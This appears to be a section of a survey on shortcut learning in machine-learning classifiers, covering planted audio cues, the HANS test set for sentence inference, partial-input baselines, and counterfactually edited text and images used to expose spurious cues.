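The most encouraging test of planted shortcuts used sound. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound. For each target, they made one training set in which a second sound always accompanied it, such as laughter with applause, and another in which the second sound never occurred. They compared the same model on test clips with and without the second sound, and found that classifiers had learned four of the five shortcuts. For example, average recall for the sound of liquid fell from 85% to 58%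 when the test clips lacked the female speech that had accompanied it in training. The exception was a ticking clock, which made no significant difference to the recognition of dogs.

To explain a model, their program silences short stretches of each clip to find those that matter most, and six audio-language models describe those stretches. A text model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into a few concepts per class, and the program keeps a concept if at least three of the six models support it. The program never receives the name of the planted sound. It produced "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking" for three of the four shortcuts. For birds with wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which a person would have to investigate by listening.

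None of the planted sounds appeared in the lists for the models trained without them, but the list for the clean applause model included "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues trace the beep to music that breaks off abruptly and the explosion to the dense noise of clapping. They knew which sounds they had planted when they read the lists, and the study had no participants who lacked that knowledge. Such a participant might have suspected the clean model of relying on a beep or an explosion. To check, they would have had to remove those sounds from the clips and see whether the prediction changed.

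## HANS: a test set built from three suspected shortcuts in sentence inference

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model is given a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis, such as "There are animals outdoors". The correct label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it does neither. Two popular datasets, SNLI and MNLI, hold about 550,000 and 425,000 such pairs. SNLI's premises are photo captions, while MNLI's come from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources. For both datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

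### Predicting the label from the hypothesis alone

A hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal its label, since "There are animals outdoors" follows from some premises and contradicts others. But *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses without premises, and the classifier labeled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI correctly. Always choosing the most common label gets about 35%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and did better than always choosing the most common label on six. On one of them, its model also beat the best published result for models that read both sentences.

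To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues compared how often each word $w$ occurs in class $c$ with how often it would occur there if words and labels were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}.$$

The result is 0 for an unrelated word and log 3 for a word found in only one of three equally common classes. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" pointed to contradiction, "because" to neutral, and "outdoors" and "animal" to entailment. Workers had probably developed habits that saved time, such as negating the premise or adding a reason to it. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since SNLI gave workers a sentence about animals outdoors as an example.

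Someone can run this kind of partial-input test without naming a cue, as long as they know that one part of the input shouldn't be enough to determine the label. A high score proves that the dataset has cues in that part, but a model that receives both sentences may not rely on them.

Gururangan and colleagues looked for reliance on cues in the hypothesis by splitting the test pairs into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three full models scored 93.4% on the pairs the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on the cues, although the remaining pairs may also be harder for other reasons. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They took pairs that a hypothesis-only model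 had got right and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. The full model generally changed its prediction to fit the new premise, despite the cue in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this work to more tasks and found that some full models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

A low score on a partial-input test doesn't prove that a dataset is free of cues, as Feng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Suppose the label is "entailment" exactly when both sentences mention a dog or neither does. The two sentences together predict the label perfectly, but neither predicts it alone. SNLI has a cue of this type. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of its entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of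 the others. A hypothesis-only model can't detect this overlap because it isn't given the premise.

### Three heuristics and thirty templates

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set around overlap between the sentences. They called it HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. It targets three rules that a model might use instead of working out what the sentences mean:

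| Heuristic | A premise entails any hypothesis that is | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The artist and the student called the judge → The student called the judge | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
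| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models used these rules partly because of how the models of the time represented sentences. Some ignored word order, so they had little except word overlap to use. The researchers also counted the MNLI training pairs that fit each rule and the pairs that contradict it. For lexical overlap, 2,158 pairs fit the rule and 261 contradict it. If counterexamples were as rare in a random test set of 10,000 pairs as they are in the training set, there would be about seven, and a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

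They therefore generated the exceptions from templates. One template for the subsequence rule is "The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. A program fills the slots to produce pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran → The actor ran". Each of the three rules has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs per template, so HANS has 30,000 pairs. They chose nouns that made sense with every verb so that a model couldn't answer by judging plausibility. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the required constructions. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a non-entailed pair was neutral or contradictory.

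BERT, then one of the best models for the task, scored 84% on MNLI's ordinary test set after training on MNLI. Its HANS results were:

| Heuristic | MNLI training pairs that fit | MNLI training pairs that contradict | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
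| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

Three older models did even worse on most of the pairs where the rules are wrong.

The results are clear because a model that always follows the heuristics scores 100% on the entailed pairs, where they are right, and 0% on the others, where they are wrong. Random guessing scores 50% on both. BERT averaged 97% on the entailed pairs and 12% on the others. People also had trouble with some of the sentences, but their errors didn't follow this pattern. Crowd workers were right on 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the others, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

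HANS does not test for other shortcuts. None of its hypotheses contains a negation, so a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction could still get a perfect score. HANS also cannot separate the effect of word overlap from that of other features all its pairs share, such as short sentences about people with jobs. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier test that comes closer to doing so by adding "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which reduces the overlap without changing the label.

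### Whether BERT had simply seen too few examples

BERT might have failed because its training data contained too few sentences of these kinds, rather than because it had learned a shortcut. McCoy and colleagues retrained it on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the same templates, which made the training set about 8% larger. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS. Its accuracy on MNLI rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so testing on MNLI alone would barely have shown the change.

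The retrained model might merely have memorised the templates. To check, they repeated the training five times, leaving out six templates each time, and tested BERT on the ones it hadn't seen. Some of the results were:

| Pair from a withheld template | Entailed? | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and the other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | No | 0% | 100% |
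| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker → The lawyer saw the banker | No | 22% | 98% |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | No | 0% | 0% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors → The banker ran | Yes | 100% | 3% |

Accuracy on withheld templates averaged 56% across the fifteen where the heuristics are wrong, compared with 12% after ordinary training. Across the fifteen where the heuristics are right, it averaged 73%, compared with 97%. BERT had partly learned to rely less on word overlap and partly learned new rules that were just as crude. For example, McCoy and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was in the passive voice.

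The training data therefore had too few counterexamples to the rule, not too few examples of the constructions themselves. After ordinary training, BERT got every pair like the first in the table wrong, even though the sentences in those pairs are about as simple as possible. Yet it was right on 98% of pairs with a premise as complicated as "The athlete who the judges admired called the manager", where the rule gave the right answer. If unfamiliar grammar had been the problem, BERT should have made errors whether or not the rule gave the right answer.

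The extra training also helped on another dataset, which tests comparisons such as whether one animal is nastier than another. On pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Later models on HANS

BERT still fails HANS after ordinary training. *UNMASK* (2026) trained it from three random starting points and reports an average accuracy of 52.4% overall. On examples where the rules give the wrong answer, BERT averaged 9.5% for lexical overlap, 1.4% for subsequences and 5.3% for constituents. The lexical-overlap figure has a standard deviation of 9.8 points across runs, so the 16% from 2019 is only a rough measure of BERT's accuracy on those examples.

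Large language models have done better. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS and four other datasets. The models did rather poorly without examples in the prompt, but one worked example improved their accuracy considerably. With examples, the largest models did much better on HANS than on ANLI, a dataset written to fool strong models, on which none scored above 70%. Madaan and colleagues found almost no HANS text in the data they used to train two models of their own, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. However, an overall score doesn't show whether the remaining errors follow the heuristics.

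Larger models may not do better on HANS if they learn the task from MNLI. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an earlier comparison in which GPT-3 and the much smaller RoBERTa did about equally well on HANS after training on MNLI. The 2019 result is therefore better evidence about MNLI as training data than about what language models can learn.

### What HANS cost and how a model can be trained to pass it

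Once a template exists, a program can generate another thousand sentence pairs with almost no extra work. But those pairs only make the estimate of a model's accuracy on that template more precise, to within about three percentage points, and don't measure its accuracy on constructions without a template.

Designing the templates takes expertise. Several come from psycholinguistic research on sentences that people misread, such as "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". Checking the test set against human judgement cost only about $400 before any marketplace fees. McCoy and colleagues paid about 200 crowd workers $2 each, but had to discard the answers of 105 who failed simple control questions.

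The templates are public, so anyone can generate training data from them. Because BERT scored perfectly after such training, a high score on HANS means little unless the reader knows what the model was trained on. New templates would restore some of the test's value, but someone would have to think of new constructions.

### Length as a cue for fake news

Finding other cues takes no linguistic knowledge. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) compared the length of real and fake articles in Ax-to-Grind, a collection of Urdu news. Fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35, because the real news was mostly short wire reports. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, reached 92.9% accuracy on a random held-out split.

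Haroon then tested the model on a second Urdu collection, Notri-Fact, in which real and fake articles both average 160 to 170 words. It classified 99.7% of them as fake, for an accuracy of 50.1%. A model trained on Notri-Fact did much better in the other direction, with 77.3% on Ax-to-Grind. (Haroon gives the failed model's macro F1, an average over the two classes, as 0.005. That figure fits the "real" class alone, and the average works out at about 0.34.)

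Haroon concludes that the model had learned to treat long articles as fake. This is plausible, but the collections also differ in subject matter, with more politics in Ax-to-Grind and more cricket and entertainment in Notri-Fact. Cutting the Ax-to-Grind articles to 50 words for both training and testing lowered accuracy only to 92.2%. This doesn't rule out length as the shortcut, because many real articles have fewer than 50 words, so they are still shorter than the truncated fakes. A better test would be to shorten the Notri-Fact articles and see whether the original model starts classifying them as real.

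The evidence from sarcasm detection is weaker. Haroon reports that a model trained on tweets gave nearly all posts from a debate forum the same label, and attributes this to the posts being longer. But ironic and other tweets averaged 13.8 and 13.7 words, so length could hardly have predicted the label during training. The paper also states elsewhere that a technical error prevented this experiment from being completed. A model trained on forum posts labeled 64.0% of the tweets correctly, not far below the 68.5% for a model trained on tweets.

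Comparing average lengths takes a few lines of code, so it makes sense for any text collection. It would not have revealed the likely cue in ISOT, an English collection of real and fake articles. The real articles all come from Reuters and are similar in length to the fake ones, yet even simple word-based classifiers scored 100% on a random held-out split, possibly by recognising Reuters' style.

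### Benchmarks that models can answer without the question or the image

A large language model may do well on partial input because it saw the benchmark during pre-training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to separate this from the use of cues. They deleted all the nouns from MNLI and ANLI and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept:

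$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{pert}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c},$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{pert}}$ are the accuracies before and after the deletion and $c$ is chance. For example, a RoBERTa model scored 87.8% on MNLI. Its $R$ of 72 means that it still scored about 73% without nouns, when guessing would give 33%.

The seven language models that answered directly kept 36–70% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though it was tested on only 400 items per dataset. Having seen the source text in pre-training made no consistent difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made 368 new pairs, using premises from Wikipedia text too new for any of the tested models to have seen. Language models wrote most of the hypotheses, and volunteers checked all the labels. All eight models kept more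 of their accuracy on new pairs in the style of MNLI than on those written to avoid MNLI's usual cues.

This is good evidence against memorisation as the main explanation. It also shows that current models can exploit these cues when little else is left. That doesn't mean they exploit them when they can read the full sentences, as Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises showed for RoBERTa.

Tests of models that take both pictures and text have the same problem. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models without the image correctly answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% in MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.0% without the visual evidence, compared with about 26% from guessing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model shown only the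 answer options, without the image or the question, chose correctly 51% of the time on MMMU-Pro, which has ten options per question.

Some of these answers come from knowledge rather than quirks of the dataset. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a question about oxaloacetate that comes with a picture of a molecule. Anyone who knows that oxaloacetate belongs to the Krebs cycle can answer without looking at the picture. A model can sometimes even work out the question from the answer options alone, so *BenchMarker* (2026) has the model guess the missing question and checks whether the guess is close to the original.

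Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate knowledge from learnable patterns by scoring a text-only model twice. They first test it without training it on the benchmark. They then divide the questions into five parts, train the model on the text and answers of four, and test it on the fifth, repeating this until it has answered every question. The gain from the first test to the second measures what the model learned from patterns in the other questions. The scores below combine the probability the model gave to the right option and, for numerical questions, how close its answer was.

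| Benchmark | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (visual questions about images) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image. Training added nothing on MMMU, so knowledge is probably the main reason. VSI-Bench and CV-Bench have strong patterns in their answers. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2", and in CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer 60 times out of 64.

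Nobody has to suspect these patterns beforehand, and the procedure took about 36 minutes on one processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. Removing the patterns takes more work and discards data. Brown and colleagues wrote separate filters for each type of question and dropped 54% of the benchmark. On the remaining questions, a video model trained on similar ones scored 32.0 without the video, down from 44.7, and 48.7 with it, down from 57.1.

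Designers can avoid much of this loss by writing questions that depend on the image from the start. In the benchmark from *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered models' accuracy by 34 to 61 percentage points, even with the easiest wording of each question.

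## Film reviews and images edited to make counterfactual pairs

A program generated the sentences in HANS from templates. Another way to build a curated split is to edit existing examples, so that each original and its edited version form a counterfactual pair. The editor can change only the content that determines the label, or change a suspected cue without changing the label.

A toy classifier labels the film review "A gripping romance with a clever ending" by adding up word scores. It has learned +1 for "gripping" and "clever", −1 for "tedious" and "clumsy", +3 for "romance" and −3 for "horror". It predicts "positive" when the total is above zero.

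| Review | Correct label | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gripping romance with a clever ending | Positive | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | Positive |
| A tedious romance with a clumsy ending | Negative | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | Positive |
| A gripping horror film with a clever ending | Positive | −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 | Negative |

Changing the opinion makes the review negative, so a prediction that stays the same suggests a shortcut. So does a prediction that changes when only the genre is edited, because the review is still positive.

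Reversing the opinion in a review can reveal a shortcut nobody has noticed, because any cue in the rest of the text stays in place and still favours the old label. The editor only has to know what makes a review negative, whereas changing the genre requires already suspecting that genre matters. But a wrong prediction on the edited review doesn't identify the cue, and the classifier may have failed only because it had never learned a word used in the edit, such as "tedious".

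### Crowd workers rewrite film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had Mechanical Turk workers reverse the opinions in 2,500 IMDb film reviews, half of them positive. The sample excluded the longest fifth of the collection to keep the editing manageable. Two workers received each review, with instructions to make the opposite label fit, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

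Over four weeks the researchers read every revised review and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. They accepted neither version for 60 reviews and picked one at random for each of the others, which left 2,440 pairs: 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

Workers also edited sentence pairs from SNLI, changing either the premise or the hypothesis, and three other workers checked each new label. In pilot studies, editing a review took about five minutes and editing a sentence took about four. Workers were paid $0.65 per edit and $0.15 per check, and the whole study cost $10,778. At those rates, editing the 5,000 reviews took about 417 hours and cost about $3,250.

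The table gives accuracy on the original and revised test reviews. The word-based classifier is a linear model that uses only how often each word occurs.

| Training reviews | Word-based, original | Word-based, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both of these sets | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
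| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

After training on original reviews, the word-based classifier did no better than guessing on the revised ones. Its most heavily weighted words included "romantic" on the positive side and "horror" on the negative side, along with words as uninformative as "my" and "script". Workers had no reason to edit these words. Suppose 60 of 100 reviews containing "horror" are negative. Once workers have reversed the opinions and kept the word, 60 of the 100 revised reviews are positive, so the link the classifier learned from the originals misleads it. A classifier trained on the revised reviews learns the opposite link, which helps explain why it fails on the originals. In the combined data, 100 reviews containing "horror" are positive and 100 are negative, so the word can't be used on its own to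 predict whether a review is positive.

Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on original reviews with the edited passages cut out. The word-based classifier classified 57.8% of ordinary test reviews correctly, so the text that workers had not edited contained some information about the label. BERT classified 49.2% correctly.

Shortcuts may not account for the whole fall in accuracy. BERT distinguished revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, so the revised text differed somewhat from the training data. Some edits also relied on sarcasm or a qualification, as when a worker changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". A model that only counts words can't interpret such edits, whether or not it has learned anything about genre.

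The sentence pairs allow a cleaner comparison because workers gave each hypothesis two new premises, one for each of the other two labels. A model that is given only the hypothesis predicts the same label for all three versions, so it gets exactly one right. One such model scored 69.0% on the original pairs, so it should score about (100 − 69.0)/2 = 15.5% on the pairs with new premises. It scored 15.4%. BERT, which was given both sentences and had trained on all of SNLI, fell from 90.4% to 54.3%. If it had ignored the premises, it would have fallen to about 5%.

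### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that dataset creators edit their own test items, because they know best what the dataset is meant to test. An original test item and its edited versions form a contrast set. The edits are small and usually change the correct answer. The creators make them without looking at a model's predictions, to avoid tailoring the test to one model's weaknesses.

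Researchers who knew the material well, in most cases the datasets' creators, made about 5,900 edits for ten datasets. This took around 300 hours in total, judging by the times reported for each dataset. The scores below are for models at or near the state of the art in 2020. The scoring rules differ between datasets, so scores are best compared within a row.

| Dataset | Task | Edits | Minutes per edit | Score, original | Score, edited | Consistency |
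|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 994 | 0.5 (text), 2 (image) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 488 | 7 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 401 | 4 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 150 | 10–15 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 217 | 3 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
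| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 947 | 1 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions about whom a text refers to | 700 | 3 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a text to a new situation | 974 | 4 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 339 | 3 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | How long or how often things happen | 646 | 1 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. For a collection $S$ of contrast sets,

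$$\text{consistency}(f)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\ \prod_{(x,y)\in s}\mathbf{1}\,[f(x)=y].$$

The product is 1 only if every prediction in the set is correct. Suppose there are three sets, each with one original and two edits. A model gets everything right in one set and misses one edit in each of the other two. Its accuracy is 7/9, or 78%, but its consistency is 1/3, or 33%.

The same accuracy gives a lower consistency score when sets are larger. A model that is right 90% of the time, with random errors, would be consistent on 81% of pairs but only 53% of sets of six. BoolQ's sets average almost six items and IMDb's have two, so their consistency scores aren't comparable.

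For pairs, consistency also helps show what kind of error a model makes. BERT was wrong on 6.2% of the original film reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones, and it got at least one review wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. The sum of the first two figures, 22.0%, nearly equals the third, which is possible only if BERT was almost never wrong on both reviews of a pair. So in nearly all of the pairs it failed, it gave both versions the same answer, although the opinion had changed.

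Edited items might be harder than the originals, so Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, using items that other team members had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. Difficulty could explain a good part of the model's 15-point fall on Quoref, but very little of its fall on IMDb.

The IMDb reviews seem to have been harder for models when experts edited them than when crowd workers did. BERT lost 9.6 points on the experts' versions, while the BERT that Kaushik and colleagues trained on 19,000 reviews lost 4.9 on the crowd workers'.

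### How the edits exposed a parser's habit

The most striking result is for UD English, where the model is a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". The editor changed this to "They demanded talks with great urgency", where it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of pairs. Gardner and colleagues concluded that it almost always gave the same answer for a given combination of verb, noun and preposition, however the phrase ended.

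A random held-out split would probably not have exposed this, because any one combination is rare and labelling sentence structure is expensive. The edits exposed it even though the editor wasn't looking for this cue. They changed the end of the phrase but kept the verb and preposition, so a parser that relied on those two words had to fail on one of the versions. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, later counted how often each verb and preposition occurred with each structure in one of the collections used for training. Many of the combinations in the edited sentences occurred more often with one structure than the other, by a margin that was statistically significant or close to it. This is consistent with the explanation, but they did not test whether the counts predict the parser's individual errors.

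The score may also be low because the editor chose ambiguous sentences. The parser was right on only 64.7% of the originals, compared with 79% for prepositions in general.

### Changes that editors don't think of

An edit tests only whether the model relies on the cues left in place, and only against the change the editor made. If every editor reverses the sentiment of a film review by replacing adjectives, the test can't show whether the model would respond to a change in the plot summary or the star rating. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can show that a model makes errors near a test item but can't confirm that it is right there, because nobody can write every possible edit.

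Editors vary in what they change. When Kaushik and colleagues compared the two workers' edits to each review, they found that both had changed only 25.5% of the places that either had changed. The overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16.2% for the longest. A second editor therefore tests many words that the first left alone, especially in a long text.

Most of the edits are of a few kinds. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, sorted the SNLI edits by type. Phrase replacements, single-word replacements and insertions made up 84%, while changes to a number or quantity made up 5% and changes to a negation 3%. In a similar set of edited BoolQ questions, only 44 of about 5,300 edits were deletions.

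A model's test accuracy depends partly on which kinds of edits the test set contains. A RoBERTa model that Joshi and He trained on 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs was right on 76.8% of the test pairs with replaced phrases, but on only 65.8% of those with deletions. If editors rarely delete anything, the lower figure has little effect on the average.

Training on a narrow set of edits can create new weaknesses. Another RoBERTa model was trained on 700 SNLI pairs and 700 versions of them with inserted words. It scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on changed negations, compared with 69.3% on changed negations for the model trained on unedited data. This may be why edited training data has had mixed results. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that adding edited SNLI pairs helped no more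 than adding a similar amount of ordinary data and could make models less robust.

Editors' habits also create new cues. If workers often turn an entailed sentence into a contradiction by adding "not", the word becomes a better predictor of contradiction. Joshi and He report that the crowd workers' edits to SNLI strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, as well as the link between word overlap and entailment that HANS tests.

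In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to explain why collecting more data doesn't dilute such habits. Suppose that a word is equally common in positive and negative examples, but a writer discards a fraction $r$ of the negative examples that contain it. Among the remaining examples with the word, the share of positive ones is

$$p=\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If the writer discards one in five, the share is 55.6% instead of 50%. That difference is about 1.1 standard errors with 100 examples, which could easily be chance, and about 3.5 with 1,000. Adding data doesn't change the strength of the habit, but it makes the habit easier for a model to learn.

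Automatic edits have similar problems. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns that swapping words from an incomplete list can add new spurious correlations. Showing editors related text from elsewhere is one way to get more varied edits. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) built a system that retrieves such text for a language model to use in its edits, and they report that it can also make people's edits more diverse.

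### Removing a pacemaker from a chest X-ray

Few people can convincingly remove a pacemaker from an X-ray, though replacing a word in a review takes seconds. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, ECCV 2024) uses a diffusion model, which makes images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The method adds some noise to the X-ray and then removes it. At each removal step, a classifier trained to recognise pacemakers steers the image towards "no pacemaker", while a penalty keeps it close to the original. The developer must therefore specify the cue in advance and have images labelled for it to train the classifier.

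The steering works best on a clean image, but the image is still noisy at every step except the last. An older method, DiME, ran a complete denoising process at each step to get a clean version. Weng and colleagues estimate one directly from the noisy image $x_t$:

$$\bar x_t=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\bar\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. This cut the time to edit 1,000 photographs of faces from about 12 hours to 46 minutes on one graphics card. Partway through, the program also begins to restore the original pixels wherever the estimate hardly differs from them, which confines the change to a small area.

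To test the method, they trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive examples had the cue, with the reverse proportions among the negative ones. They then removed the cue from test images that had it, added it to those that didn't, and measured how much the predicted probability of the label changed on average:

| Label | Cue | Trained at 100% | Trained at 75% | Trained at 50% |
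|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler markings | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grew with the strength of the planted correlation in all four tasks. But it wasn't zero at 50%, where the cue was unrelated to the label, so a developer who tested one model and measured a change of 0.15 for pacemakers couldn't tell from that number whether the model relied on them.

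The direction of the change is more informative. Removing a pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average in the 100% model and by 0.14 in the 75% model, and raised it by 0.01 in the 50% model. In the balanced 50% model, increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, which could happen if the edits had small, unrelated side effects.

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that some edits change more than the cue. The generator may have learned that pacemakers go with heart disease, and so may remove signs of the disease along with the pacemaker. To reduce this risk, they trained the pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease. They checked the edits automatically, by measuring how realistic the images were and how much they differed from the originals. For faces, they also used a separate network to detect changes in facial attributes. An edit to the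 smile changed about three attributes on average, though some of these may naturally go with smiling. Checking edits to medical images by eye takes expertise, as Delzer and Bender found with tissue images.

### LANCE and the breed of a sled dog

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) generates image edits without naming a cue. One model writes a caption for a photograph, and a language model changes one thing in the caption: the subject, the object, the background, an adjective or the type of image (photograph or painting, for example). A filter discards captions that alter the class name. An image generator then edits the photograph to match the new caption, and automatic checks remove edits that don't fit the caption.

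Applying this to 750 images from 15 ImageNet classes produced 781 edited images. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.9% on the originals to 74.0% on the edited images, and three other models lost between 4 and 8 points. Passing the originals through the generator without changing the caption barely changed accuracy, so redrawing the images doesn't alone explain the drop.

The individual edits are more useful than the averages. When the program replaced the huskies in front of a dog sled with schnauzers, ResNet-50 no longer recognised the sled. The model's confidence also dropped with other breeds that commonly pull sleds, though nobody had suggested breed as a cue. Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar caption edits within a class and looked for groups that consistently changed the model's confidence, to separate such patterns from one-off errors.

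Fifteen people also checked 50 of the edited images. They judged the original label still plausible in 95% of cases, and rated how well the edits matched the captions at 3.7 out of 5. The remaining 5% is large next to a fall of 5.9 points, although Prabhu and colleagues consider bad edits too rare to matter much. If the label no longer applied to 5% of the images, and ResNet-50 had been right on four fifths of the originals, those images alone could account for 4 points of the fall. The sled result doesn't have this problem, because the sled is visibly still there.

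Some edits changed more than intended. In one photograph labelled "space bar", the image generator replaced the typewriter with a stapler, so the label was no longer correct. Changing "woman" to "middle-aged woman" in the caption of a "miniskirt" picture also changed her clothes, and changing "people" to "athletes" changed their apparent race. The generator was an early version of Stable Diffusion, so a newer one might make fewer such mistakes.

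LANCE can only edit what the caption mentions or what the language model adds. A caption for one of the PASCAL VOC horse pictures would probably describe the horse, the rider and the field, but not the copyright tag in the corner.

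## Chest radiographs tested at a second hospital

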